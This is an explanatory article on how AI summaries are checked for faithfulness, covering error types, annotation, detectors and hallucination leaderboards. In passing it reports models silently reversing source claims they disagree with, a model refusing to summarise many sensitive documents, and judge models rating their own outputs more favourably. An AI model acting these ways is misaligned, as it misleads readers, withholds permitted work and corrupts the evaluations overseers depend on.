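# How faithfully AI systems summarise their sources, and how they compare with people in accuracy and self-knowledge

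## What makes a summary faithful?

A summary is a short account of one or more longer documents that a reader can use in place of the originals. People wrote nearly all summaries until a few years ago. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarise news, research papers, medical records and legal documents for very large numbers of readers, many of whom never open the original. Those readers depend on what researchers call faithfulness. A summary is faithful if its sources support every claim it contains. An unsupported claim is a hallucination, and a system's hallucination rate is usually the share of its summaries that contain at least one.

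Published error rates vary enormously. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% in that field. Differences between models and between documents presumably explain some of this variation. But researchers also disagree about what counts as an error, what evidence a checker may consult, and whether to count each wrong claim or each summary that contains one. Each of these choices can change the rate substantially even when the summaries are the same.

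### Faithfulness and truth

Suppose a guidebook writer wrongly claims that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. A summary that repeats the claim is faithful because it passes on what the writer wrote, even though the claim is false. The summary "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" is true but unfaithful, because it gives its reader a wrong belief about what is in the guidebook. Researchers use "factuality" to mean truth about the world, whether or not the source contains it.

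Some researchers assume that the source is true. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) treated the news articles they used as correct, so in their scheme no summary can be both faithful and false. That simplification is fair for news, but it works poorly for a legal pleading or a patient's account of their symptoms, where the summary is meant to record what somebody claimed.

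In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully models summarise sources that conflict with their training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each pair built from one template and differing only in the central claim, which agreed with the models' training in one document and conflicted with it in the other. All 22 model versions summarised the conflicting documents less faithfully than the others, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. When the prompt was a plain request for a summary, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting the conflicting claim faithfully in 66.7% of cases.

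Some unfaithful summaries softened "confirmed" to "claims", some inserted words such as "falsely", and the worst stated the opposite of the source without signalling the change. A separate, clearly marked disclaimer counted as acceptable. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by refusing to write a summary (46.6% of cases, against 1.3% for silent reversal). The openly available Tulu-3 70B, after a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases. A single rate of unfaithfulness would obscure this difference, which matters because a refusal misleads nobody. The figures show how strongly truth and faithfulness can conflict, but they are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary text, because the documents were artificial and each presented its claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution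 study.

### The kinds of error

The following source is invented.

> Researchers at Northfield Hospital gave 120 adults with chronic insomnia either a weekly online course or a leaflet. After eight weeks, people on the course were falling asleep 19 minutes sooner, on average, than people with the leaflet. A quarter of the course group had dropped out. The team wrote that the benefit may last but called for a longer trial. Helen Marsh, a pharmacist who took no part in the trial, said the course could replace sleeping pills for some patients.

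A faithful one-sentence summary might read: "In a trial of 120 adults with chronic insomnia, those given an online course fell asleep 19 minutes sooner than those given a leaflet after eight weeks, though a quarter of the course group dropped out." Each summary below is unfaithful in one way.

| Error | Summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | People with the leaflet fell asleep 19 minutes sooner than people on the course. | The groups have changed places. |
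| Addition | The £40 online course helped adults with chronic insomnia fall asleep sooner. | The source gives no price. |
| Omission | Adults with chronic insomnia fell asleep 19 minutes sooner on an online course than with a leaflet. | The reader never learns that a quarter of the course group dropped out. |
| Overgeneralisation | Online courses help people fall asleep sooner. | One course, tested on 120 adults with chronic insomnia, has become all courses and all people. |
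| Lost hedge | The benefit of the course lasts. | The team wrote "may last". |
| Wrong attribution | The Northfield team said the course could replace sleeping pills for some patients. | An outside pharmacist said it. |

Unlike the other examples, the summary with the omission is faithful by the definition above, because the source supports every word of it. But its reader will trust the result more than the trial justifies, and any method that checks each claim in a summary against the source will pass it.

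The usual terms for the remaining errors come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An intrinsic error misrepresents material from the source, such as by swapping the two groups. An extrinsic error adds something that is not in the source, like the £40. Some schemes use finer categories. For example, *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of summaries for analysts, distinguishes errors about what happened, who was involved, and circumstances such as time and place.

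A dropped hedge is hard to classify as either an intrinsic or an extrinsic error. "The benefit lasts" doesn't contradict "the benefit may last", and it introduces no new subject. *InFi-Check* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, classes this kind of change as an intrinsic error. In its example, a forecast that 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion in cinema takings becomes a statement that 2023 "reached" it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested models as error detectors and told them to treat wording more certain than the document as fabricated, which is closer to an extrinsic error. It allowed wording less certain than the document, but Zahraei and colleagues count that as a failure too.

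Researchers are similarly divided over attribution. Suppose a summary stated flatly that the course could replace sleeping pills for some patients, with no mention of Helen Marsh. Ding and colleagues would accept it, because they treat a quotation from a clearly named speaker as reliable and ask for signs of doubt only when the speaker is anonymous. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a stricter checklist for judge models, which are language models that grade other models' output. It includes a question on whether the summary attributes each claim to the people who made it and avoids presenting it as a general consensus.

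### The study that fixed the terms

Maynez and colleagues randomly selected 500 articles from a collection of BBC news stories. For each article, they collected one-sentence summaries from four neural systems of the time, plus the BBC journalist's introductory sentence. Three trained annotators read all 2,500 pairs of article and summary, marked any words the article did not support, and labelled each error intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated when all three had marked at least one word in it. The share of hallucinated summaries ranged from 73.1% to 79.3% across the four systems, and most of the errors were extrinsic.

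The rate for the journalists' own sentences was 76.9%, partly because a BBC introduction sits above the article and often carries a fact that the article never repeats, such as a first name or the year of an election. Systems trained on such pairs learnt to add facts as well, but less successfully. The page layout doesn't explain intrinsic errors, which appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' sentences and 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems'. The headline rate therefore reflects the data as much as the systems, and none of the four systems resembles a current model. Most errors still seem to be extrinsic, though. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), a study of book-length summaries, extrinsic errors made up 95% of all faithfulness errors.

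Maynez and colleagues argued that hallucinations are acceptable when they add true background knowledge that improves the summary. They had annotators check the hallucinated system summaries against outside sources such as Wikipedia, and even for the best system over 90% of the hallucinations proved false. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reported that much hallucinated content is true and can supply useful background. The findings may differ partly because Cao and colleagues judged individual entities, such as names and places, while Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as true only if everything in it was true. One of the summaries in Maynez and colleagues' paper correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, a fact missing from the article, but counts as false because it also invents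 a politician called Zac Goldwin.

### When a true addition is an error

Suppose a summary of the Northfield trial for general readers explains that insomnia counts as chronic once it has lasted about three months. That is the usual clinical definition and it helps the reader, but it does not appear in the source. The explanation is a hallucination under source-only checking, which compares each claim only with the source, but it passes under outside-knowledge checking, which also lets the checker consult reference works or the web.

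Ding and colleagues put the difference into symbols. Let D be the document, E the body of outside knowledge, and s a sentence of the summary, and read D ⊨ s as "s follows from D". Leaving aside sentences that are ambiguous or state no fact, there are four cases:

- s is supported if D ⊨ s.
- s is contradicting if D ⊨ ¬s, so that the document implies its negation.
- s is fabricated if D implies neither s nor its negation, and D and E together do not imply s either.
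- s is "out-dependent" if D alone does not imply s but D and E together do.

The explanation of chronic insomnia belongs in the last group, as does an example from their data in which an article mentions a golfer winning a green jacket and the summary mentions the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would read that as a paraphrase, but other readers would have to look it up. The scheme assumes that D and E never conflict. This assumption is necessary because, in ordinary logic, a contradictory set of statements implies everything. With the guidebook as D and astronomy as E, any sentence would pass.

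The choice between a lenient and a source-only standard can greatly change the measured error rate. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. About 6% of the sentences written by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, contradicted the source or were fabricated. A further 16% fell into an undecided group, which across all the models consisted mostly of out-dependent sentences. For the same GPT-5 text, a lenient checker would report an error rate near 6%, while a strict source-only checker could report one approaching 22%.

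Whether a checker may look beyond the source can also reverse a comparison between people and machines. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared the human-written reference summaries supplied with five datasets against summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each score was the share of claims that a checker could verify. On research papers rewritten for the public, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models between 0.724 and 0.752 when the checker used only the source. When it could also consult the web, the human score rose to about its level on the other kinds of document. The paper concludes that the writers had added accurate background. On the other four datasets, the human summaries scored higher even with source-only checking, so the reversal was limited to explanatory writing. The models' prompt for the science papers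 also invited them to explain technical terms, while the other four prompts forbade anything absent from the source.

Medical writing for patients raises the same difficulty. *PlainQAFact* (2025), a method for checking plain-language summaries of medical research, first sorts sentences into those that simplify the source and those that explain something beyond it. It retrieves outside evidence only for the explanations, so a sentence on what a bronchodilator is can pass even if the abstract never mentions one. This seems a sensible compromise, but a reader may take a true addition for a finding of the study, and checking it against an encyclopedia won't show that the researchers never reported it. Checking against the source alone is safer for a court filing or a patient's record, where it matters who stated what.

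### Errors per claim and errors per summary

Suppose a system gets 2% of its claims wrong, errors are independent, and each summary contains 15 claims. The chance that all 15 are right is 0.98^15, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one error is about 26%. The same system can therefore be described as getting 98% of claims right or as making an error in about one summary in four. At the same accuracy, a summary of 5 claims has a 10% chance of containing an error and a summary of 30 claims has a 45% chance, so a model that writes longer summaries will look worse on a per-summary count even if its claims are just as accurate.

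The 26% figure assumes that errors occur independently. It would be only 2% if every summary were either wholly right or wholly wrong, and 30% if no summary contained more than one error. Ding and colleagues estimated how often one unfaithful sentence follows another and found only weak dependence. Their sample doesn't rule out some clustering, but the result suggests that assuming independence gives a reasonable first guess. On that assumption, if 6% of GPT-5's sentences are unfaithful and a summary has about five sentences, the average in Ding and colleagues' data, roughly 27% of summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence.

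By the strict definition, one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful, but people asked for a single verdict don't seem to apply that rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge summaries from four benchmarks sentence by sentence and compared the results with human annotators' verdicts on whole summaries. On two benchmarks, the human verdicts tracked the average of the sentence judgments more closely than the worst one for all five models; on the other two, this held for three of the five. In one benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed as faithful. A human reviewer checked a sample of those and found that 22 of the 28 flagged sentences were unsupported. Hallucination rates based on whole-summary verdicts may therefore be too low by the strict definition.

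If a summary has a one-in-four chance of containing an error, readers must either check everything against the source, which defeats much of the purpose, or have some way of telling which summaries to check. We therefore need to know how often summaries by models and by people contain errors, as counted by human readers or automatic detectors. We also need to know whether the confidence of the summariser, model or person, matches its accuracy, a property called calibration.

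## How is faithfulness measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Researchers count the errors in a set of summaries by comparing each one with its source. They can ask people to do this, train a small model to score each summary, or prompt a large language model to act as the judge. Careful human reading is slow and expensive, so large comparisons of models generally rely on automatic detectors. Researchers test these detectors against human labels, but people disagree about the labels more than one might expect.

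### Human annotation

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, collected summaries of 75 short passages from ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, reviewed the 750 summaries, with at least two reading each one. They marked every stretch of text that the passage did not support, using a tool that highlighted the passage sentences closest in meaning to the text being checked. They labelled each error "benign" if it was true or sensible enough for a reader to accept, "questionable" if people might differ on whether it was an error, and otherwise "unwanted". Each summary received the worst label given to any of its errors.

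The annotators worked alone at first and then discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was as low as 0 in the first round. After discussion it reached 0.749 for telling clean summaries from those with unwanted errors, but only 0.582 when questionable summaries formed a separate category.

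A model's rank can depend on how borderline cases are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate on these passages was 48% counting only unwanted errors, 61% with questionable ones included, and 83% with benign ones as well. Its rank among the ten models moved from joint third to seventh as a result. It often added true background, so its rank depends largely on whether such additions are counted as errors.

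Individual annotators also make plain mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 people to check models' answers against documents, some very long. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The study used answers to questions rather than summaries, but checking either against a source is much the same task. People also differ over where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared the words each annotator marked in 154 model outputs with the words most of the others marked. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.65 for overlapping characters and 0.29 for exact boundaries.

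Some established datasets seem to contain many wrong labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the summaries in two older collections of news summaries. Two members of the team then reviewed cases where either model disagreed with the human label. When both models disagreed with it, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other. The 55 included all 34 summaries that both models had flagged and the original annotators had passed. The reviewers could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, so the figures probably overstate how often the models were right. But an error is easier to confirm than to find, and a detector that finds one the annotators missed will be scored as wrong.

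### A trained classifier

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, developed a widely used detector called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). HHEM scores how well a source supports a summary, from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). The approach comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), researchers first applied inference models to summaries in 2019 and found that models trained on the standard inference datasets did poorly on summaries. Later developers trained on fact-checking data instead.

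The open version of HHEM can score the same two sentences differently depending on which is the source and which is the summary. If the source places the speaker in California and the summary places them in the United States, the score is 0.65. With the sentences swapped, the score falls to 0.13, because someone in the United States need not be in California. A true summary can also score low if it contradicts the source. A summary that gives the capital of France as Paris scores 0.01 when the source gives it as Berlin.

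For its public leaderboard, Vectara prompts each model to summarise thousands of articles using only the information in them, and scores every summary with HHEM. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately. The cut-off makes the results easy to read, but a summary at 0.49 counts the same as one at 0.01.

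HHEM figures also depend on which version of HHEM produced them. The open version is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, but on summaries from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with human labels, it caught only 32% of the hallucinated ones. In *Hallucination Detection*, Vectara's own comparison on RAGTruth summaries, the commercial version, which the leaderboard now uses, caught at least 76% of hallucinated summaries at every source length tested, while the open version never caught more than 38%. Vectara sells the commercial version, so an independent test would be more convincing.

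### Checking claim by claim

A judge model can read a whole summary and give one verdict, but many systems split the summary into claims first. Suppose a summary of the invented Northfield insomnia trial gets the main result right but attributes the pharmacist's remark about sleeping pills to the researchers. The check would go as follows:

1. The judge model splits the summary into claims that make sense alone: the trial had 120 adults with chronic insomnia; people on the course fell asleep 19 minutes sooner than people with the leaflet; a quarter of the course group dropped out; the researchers said the course could replace sleeping pills for some patients.
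2. It compares each claim with the source. The last one fails, because Helen Marsh said it and she took no part in the trial.
3. It combines the verdicts, either by reporting the share of supported claims, here 75%, or by failing the whole summary.

This shows where the error is, which a single score does not. But the score depends on how the summary is split into claims. If the model had listed the number of patients and their diagnosis as separate claims, the same summary would have scored 80%. Belikova and Rykov warn that claim-level scores are not interchangeable when different methods produced the claims. A careless split can also produce claims that nobody can check, such as "they fell asleep 19 minutes sooner" without saying who "they" are.

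### A deliberately hard test

Most summaries in ordinary use are faithful, so a detector that passed every summary could have high accuracy without catching any unfaithful ones. Researchers therefore usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries caught and the share of faithful ones passed. Passing every summary scores 50%, as does random guessing.

Bao and colleagues chose the FaithBench passages by running five popular detectors on existing summaries and keeping the passages that caused the most disagreement. Most of the detectors they tested had a balanced accuracy close to 50%. The best, a claim-splitting method called RAGAS with GPT-4o as the judge, reached 62.3%. For most detectors, the most common mistake by far was accepting a summary that contained an unwanted error. These results are a poor guide to performance on ordinary text, because when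 detectors disagree about a summary, some of them must be wrong. Several of the tested detectors had also been used to select the passages, which put them at a particular disadvantage.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, got much better results by showing the judge model some examples. Their method, FaithJudge, gives the judge an article together with nine summaries of it that people have already annotated, including the marked errors and their labels. The judge then assesses a tenth summary of the same article. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%. The best earlier method, which used the same model without the examples, reached 68.8%. (Both figures leave out benign and questionable cases, so they aren't comparable with the 62.3% above.)

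FaithJudge caught 322 (81%) of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 (13%) of the 203 clean ones. It caught more errors when given more examples, presumably because different models make errors on the same parts of an article. It was much less consistent on borderline cases, flagging 34 of 84 benign summaries and 38 of 67 questionable ones. Qi and colleagues found the same difficulty with other judge models, which were weakest at detecting additions that were true but absent from the source.

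FaithJudge needs annotated summaries of the same article as the summary it is judging, so it can't be used on a summary of a new document. It suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles, where it seems a real improvement. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, FaithJudge ranked six in a different order from the human annotators, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard. Like the other methods here, it would give full marks to a system that copied the article word for word, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge.

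It is unclear whether splitting a summary into claims makes detection more accurate. On FaithBench, Bao and colleagues found that two claim-splitting tools running on GPT-4o beat GPT-4o's verdicts on whole summaries by 5 to 10 points. Tamber and colleagues found the reverse across four datasets, where GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked claims and about 77% when it judged whole summaries.

### How well current detectors do

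*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tests a system that detects unsupported claims by combining the answers of three models. On LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims with human labels, the system had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, matching the best score published as of November 2026. On average across the benchmark's 11 datasets, it accepted 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it, but they froze the system before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

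A good general-purpose model may do about as well alone as within a larger system. One of the three models in GauntletScore is a frontier model. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, it scored 79.6% alone and the whole system scored 80.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier, *TofuEval* (2024) had found that GPT-4 and other language models were poor judges of dialogue summaries and that specialised detectors could beat them. The best choice of model still depends on the task. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none was best both at deciding whether a source was relevant and at deciding whether it supported a claim.

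Despite the 79.5% average, results were weak on the part of the benchmark most like everyday summarisation, which pairs full CNN articles with summaries of several sentences. The six published systems with the highest averages scored only 64% to 68% on this part. Hobbs and Hinson's system reached 76%, partly by checking one sentence at a time, but it still missed 24 of the 57 bad summaries. On one-sentence news summaries that paraphrase heavily, it caught 85% of the bad ones but also rejected 35% of the good ones.

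Detectors were also less accurate on longer sources. Chen and colleagues used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 as a judge fell from 0.71 on sources of under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on sources of over 5,000, and the other detectors' scores fell further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer systems may do better. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81% on sources of under 200 words and 77% on those of 800 or more.

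Some claims of much higher accuracy come from easier tests. Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset in which a model had been asked to insert errors, but the same method reached about 0.67 on errors that models had made naturally. Using a model to supply the "correct" labels is just as misleading. Chen and colleagues replaced human labels with those of a judge model, then tested a second judge that was identical except for a few examples in its prompt. Because the two judges made the same mistakes, the second appeared to be 93% accurate, but it was 74% accurate against human labels.

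### Judges that favour their own output

The same companies' models often serve as both summariser and judge, which creates a risk of self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This tendency is hard to measure because the judge's own output may actually be better.

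*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by holding the answer fixed. The study compared the rank each judge gave its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names seems to do little to protect against this bias, since revealing them reduced it slightly, by about 8%.

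Ranking medical answers depends more on taste than checking a claim against a source does, and some evidence suggests that self-preference is weaker in faithfulness checks. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge a group that included themselves, and none ranked itself first. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, found slightly fewer hallucinations in o3-mini's responses than in its own. This rules out blatant favouritism in those three models, but not a small bias.

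Judge models may also favour machine-written text in general, which could distort comparisons between people and machines. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a paper on bias in the evaluation of summaries, cites earlier work in which judge models often preferred text by other models to text by people. Some leaderboards combine judges from several companies so that no model's preference for its own text decides the result, but this would not remove a preference that all the judges share.

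### Correcting for detector error

If we know how often a detector makes each kind of mistake, we can estimate the true hallucination rate from the observed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. Let θ be the true share of bad summaries, s the share of bad summaries that the detector catches, and f the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags. The share it flags overall, p, is then

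p = sθ + f(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

If a detector catches 80% of bad summaries, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 10% of all the summaries it checks, the true share of bad summaries is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 summaries, about 67 are bad, and the detector catches about 53 of them and misses about 13. It also flags about 47 of the 933 good ones, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

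When errors are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to f, the detector's false-alarm rate. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of good summaries instead of 5%, the same observed 10% implies a true rate of 10.3%. If it wrongly flags 8%, the true rate is only 2.8%. Estimating f precisely takes a lot of human checking. Even a sample of 200 good summaries would measure a 5% false-alarm rate only to within about 3 percentage points either way.

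The values of s and f also have to come from material similar to the summaries being checked. FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of clean summaries on FaithBench. If we used that figure to correct an observed rate of 10% on ordinary news, the formula would give a negative rate, probably because false alarms are less common on easier text.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can make an estimate less accurate when the judge is weak. The formula divides by s − f, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 84%, s − f is 0.68, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes about 1.5 points in the estimate. At 62%, s − f is 0.24, and the same error becomes about four points.

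The paper also warns against using one pair of values for several models. Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 6.7%, but one paraphrases more, so the detector wrongly flags 8% of its good summaries and 5% of the other's. The observed rates will be 12.8% and 10.0%. Correcting both with f set to 5% gives 10.4% and 6.7%, which widens the gap from 2.8 to 3.7 points even though the true rates are equal. A lead of two or three points on a leaderboard could easily arise this way.

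## How often do current models misstate a document they have been given?

The strongest models now seem to put an unsupported claim in roughly one summary in ten. Websites that track the best-known hallucination leaderboard reported rates of 8.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 9.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 12.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. OpenAI's much smaller GPT-5.4 nano reportedly did better than all three, at 3.1%. These four figures are second-hand, and the detector used to produce them makes mistakes. In another large test, leading models failed about a quarter of the time or more, though errors by the judge models account for part of that.

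### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, which runs the leaderboard, rebuilt it in late 2025 around 7,731 articles, up from 1,000. The longest are about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software company's profile of the project, gives a range of 50 to 24,000 words and says Vectara keeps the articles private so that developers can't tune their models to them. The subjects include sport, politics, medicine and law. Vectara classes about half the articles as complex. It gives a news feature about panic attacks as an example of a simple article, and a chip manual explaining which pins set a device's startup order as an example of a complex one.

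The prompt limits the model to the passage, forbids inference and caps the summary at 20% of the original's length. A model that can't summarise the passage must reply with a set sentence. Background information that isn't in the passage counts as an error, even if it is true.

When Vectara's new leaderboard opened, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Every model in Vectara's comparison did worse on complex articles than on simple ones.

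With this many articles, a measured rate of 10% has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points either way, so the reported 1.2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is probably too large to come from chance in the choice of articles. It could still come from detector error.

### Why rates near 1% are out of date

Much lower figures were normal until recently. On 29 April 2025, Vectara's previous leaderboard had Gemini 2.0 Flash in first place at 0.7%, with OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 0.8% and GPT-4.5 at 1.2%. The models were summarising 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and Daily Mail news stories, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. The test had become too easy to distinguish between these models. Rates of 0.7% and 1.2% mean seven and twelve bad summaries in 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Vectara gave this bunching of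 scores as a reason for replacing the dataset.

It also changed the prompt and moved to a newer version of its detector. The rise from around 1% to around 10% doesn't mean that models got worse. The published figures don't show how much of the rise comes from harder articles and how much from a detector that catches more misstatements.

The old rates were probably too low even for the old models. FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues built around human-annotated examples, has a leaderboard that covers question answering and descriptions of structured data as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists o3-mini-high at 12.5% and GPT-4.5 at 11.9%, ten or more times their rates on the news stories. Some of that gap must come from the different tasks, but some probably comes from errors that the older detector missed, because FaithJudge's labels matched human annotators'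 labels much better than earlier detectors' did.

### FACTS Grounding

The main alternative to Vectara's test is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched in December 2024. Each of its 1,719 examples consists of a document, a request about it, and an instruction to answer only from the document. A year later, in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the same prompts, changed the judges, and made the test one of four parts of a larger benchmark. The other parts cover questions about images, facts recalled from memory, and the use of a search engine.

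The benchmark's overall score averages its four parts, so it is a poor guide to how well a model sticks to a document. Only the grounding scores are relevant here. Gemini 3 Pro came first overall with 68.8% but fourth on grounding. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% on grounding but only 30.6% on facts from memory.

People wrote the grounding requests, which include summaries, rewrites and questions about documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law. One gives the model a study of pregnancy outcomes in women over 40 and asks for a summary of the three kinds of complication it examined. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, score each response in two steps:

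1. Each judge decides whether the document supports everything in the response that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response. The grounding score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.
2. The judges then decide whether the response properly addresses the request, and those that don't count as failures too. "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too" would fail as a summary of a detailed research report, even though every word is supported.

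The second step prevents a model from doing well by saying almost nothing. It also means that a response can fail FACTS without containing a hallucination.

In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%), each with a margin of error of about two points. Newer models did not always do better: GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below the model it replaced. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

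The judges are not accurate enough to show that even the best models misstate a document a quarter of the time. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published precision and recall figures imply that people rated 252 responses as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, and that the judges' verdicts were as follows.

| Judge | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) |
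|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 69 | 46 |

At these rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim and never dodged a request would score only about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%. Putting the two judges' average error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula from the previous section gives a true failure rate of about 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23% for GPT-5. These estimates could easily be wrong by ten points, because the judges are weak and the sample is small, but they suggest that the raw scores make the best models look considerably worse than they are.

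The change of judges also explains why the top score fell from 83.6% in December 2024 to 74.2% a year later on the same prompts. By the same calculation, the three original judges detected only 10, 19 and 20 of the 68 ungrounded responses. The 2024 scores were therefore too high, and the drop does not show that the models got worse.

Self-preference may also have affected the scores. The top four models in December 2025 all came from Google or OpenAI, and two of them were judges. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies to limit this problem. If there is a bias, it doesn't extend to all of the two companies' models, since OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and its o4-mini came last of the 15 models with 29.3%.

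### Why small models do so well on Vectara's test

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 nano makes far fewer errors than GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite makes far fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. Several explanations are possible, and some can be tested with the published figures.

Refusals are the easiest to rule out, at least for the launch results. A model could improve its rate by declining the hardest articles, since refusals don't count, but Vectara's launch ranking included only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. If Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had refused the full 5% and would have got all of those articles wrong, counting them as errors would raise its rate from 3.3% to about 8.1% (0.95 × 3.3% + 5%), still well below Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%.

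Longer summaries push up a per-summary rate, but probably not by enough. Suppose both Google models got each claim wrong equally often and differed only in how many claims they made. Flash-Lite produced clean summaries 96.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 86.4% of the time. If errors are independent, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need k times as many claims, where

0.967^k = 0.864,

which gives k ≈ 4.4. It is hard to believe that one model's summaries were more than four times as long as another's when both had the same instructions. Among the top seven models on Vectara's old leaderboard, average length ranged only from 61 to 80 words, and the models with longer summaries had no higher rates. The long articles in the new dataset leave more room for differences in length, so this explanation may account for some of the gap.

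Reasoning, another suggested cause of the errors, looks more like something that large recent models have in common. Many of these models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and Vectara noted that several of them had error rates above 10%. But in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, the three lowest rates belong to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, all of which can reason in this way, while older models that answer directly, such as GPT-4o, did worse. The reasoning model o3-mini-high was also joint second on Vectara's old leaderboard. Settling the question would require running one model on the same articles with reasoning switched on and off.

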